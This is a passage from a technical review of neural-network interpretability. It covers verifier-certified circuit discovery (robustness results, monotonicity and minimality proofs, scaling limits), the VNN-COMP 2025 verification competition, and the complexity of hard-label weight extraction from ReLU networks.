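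They tested this on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to work for inputs close to any of three images, which came from the same class except in TaxiNet, where the output is a number. For comparison, they ran the same search but tested circuits only on the images themselves, then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits were robust.

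| Network | Parts | Image tests: time, circuit size | Of these, robust | With verifier: time, circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s, 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s, 6.8 |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.31 s, 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s, 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 s, 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s, 29.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s, 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s, 19.2 |

The circuits found with the verifier are robust by construction and only slightly larger than the others, but finding them took thousands of times longer. Most of the circuits found from image tests failed on changes to the images so small that people can hardly see them. This is direct evidence that matching the network on a few examples does not guarantee matching it even on very similar inputs.

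The failure rate depends on how agreement is defined. The table's criterion limits the change in the correct class's score or, for TaxiNet, in the predicted number. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the winning class on MNIST to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the image-tested circuits were robust, with about five neurons each. Because a verifier searches for the worst input in the region, a circuit that fails may still work on nearly every input there.

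The size of the region matters at least as much. On MNIST, letting each input value vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average size of a certified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the image-tested circuits were robust. A certificate for a larger region may thus require nearly the whole network, which would explain little. These results cover tiny regions around three images, far short of a guarantee for every possible image.

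The patching results need more caution. Certified MNIST circuits averaged 17.0 neurons with patching, compared with 20.0 when removed neurons were set to zero. One likely reason is that patching gives the removed neurons values from nearly identical images, so they still carry much of the original information. In a related experiment that combined both guarantees, one run certified an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept about 66 of 72 filters. The verifier timed out on 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits checked for the comparison, and the reported robustness rates exclude them.

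### Proving that a circuit is the smallest

Adolfi and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of deletions finds such a circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property they call monotonicity. The XOR network above lacks this property because the first component works alone but fails when the second is added. Monotonicity reduces the number of checks to one per component, but each check may still be a hard verification problem.

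They prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and the network can produce any mixture of activations taken from different inputs in the patching region. The last condition is very hard to meet because the activations in one layer determine those in the next, so the network usually cannot produce the first layer's activations from one image together with the second layer's from another. Taken literally, the theorem seems to cover few networks with several layers.

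Monotonicity would also make it possible to prove that a circuit is as small as possible. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks the behaviour. Under monotonicity, every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and a smallest set that does this is a smallest circuit. In the four-unit network on the input (1, 1), every blocking set contains both a and c, so either unit alone is a smallest circuit.

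Finding all the blocking sets is usually infeasible, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. For the 34-neuron network, Hadad and colleagues tested the 6,579 groups of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than the resulting bound, as expected under monotonicity, and some of the circuits found by ordinary one-at-a-time deletion matched it exactly. If monotonicity holds in those cases, deletion found a smallest possible circuit for those images. Of the results in this section, this is the clearest example of a heuristic doing better than the theorems' worst case, but the network was very small.

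### Time limits and network sizes

The reported times cannot establish how running time grows with network size. Dividing each total by the number of components gives about 18 to 23 seconds per component for TaxiNet, MNIST and GTSRB, and 41 for CIFAR-10. Hadad and colleagues limited branch and bound to 45 seconds per query, which prevents running times from exploding. If a query runs out of time, the search has no certificate and cannot safely remove the component, so hard instances would lead to larger circuits instead of much longer runs. The four networks also differ in architecture, regions and tolerances, and TaxiNet ran on different hardware.

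An annual competition compares verifiers more systematically. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an event with 8 teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. To keep the comparison fair, all the tools run on hardware of equal cost, and the teams must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test problems. The share of problems a tool solves still depends on the chosen networks, properties and time limits, so a high score does not show that verification will scale to networks outside the benchmarks.

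Judging by their layer sizes, the four networks that Hadad and colleagues used have roughly 10,000 to 270,000 weights. CodeLlama-13B, which Edge Pruning could handle, has 13 billion, nearly 50,000 times as many as the largest of the four, and leading language models are even larger. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are too limited for state-of-the-art models but expect them to improve. Tighter bounds on each layer would help. However, the number of undecided units tends to grow with the size of both the network and the region, so success on small networks is weak evidence that verifiers will work on large ones.

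### Recovering a network from its answers

Research on recovering a network's weights by querying it also tests theory against practice. In the hard-label setting, the researcher sees only the class that the network assigns to each input. Carlini and colleagues proposed a method for ReLU networks that they claimed needs only polynomially many queries. It relies on finding inputs at which each neuron switches on or off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) examined 20-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothing, and found neurons whose chance of switching on random inputs fell exponentially with depth. The earlier method could need exponentially many queries for such networks, because missing even one neuron that is almost always on causes errors in later layers. A supposedly easy task was therefore hard for the proposed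 method on trained networks, whereas worst-case theorems usually make tasks look harder than they are in practice. But the paper also proposes a way around the obstacle, which uses information from the next layer to reproduce the network's behaviour on nearly all inputs, so its experiments do not show that the task itself is hard.
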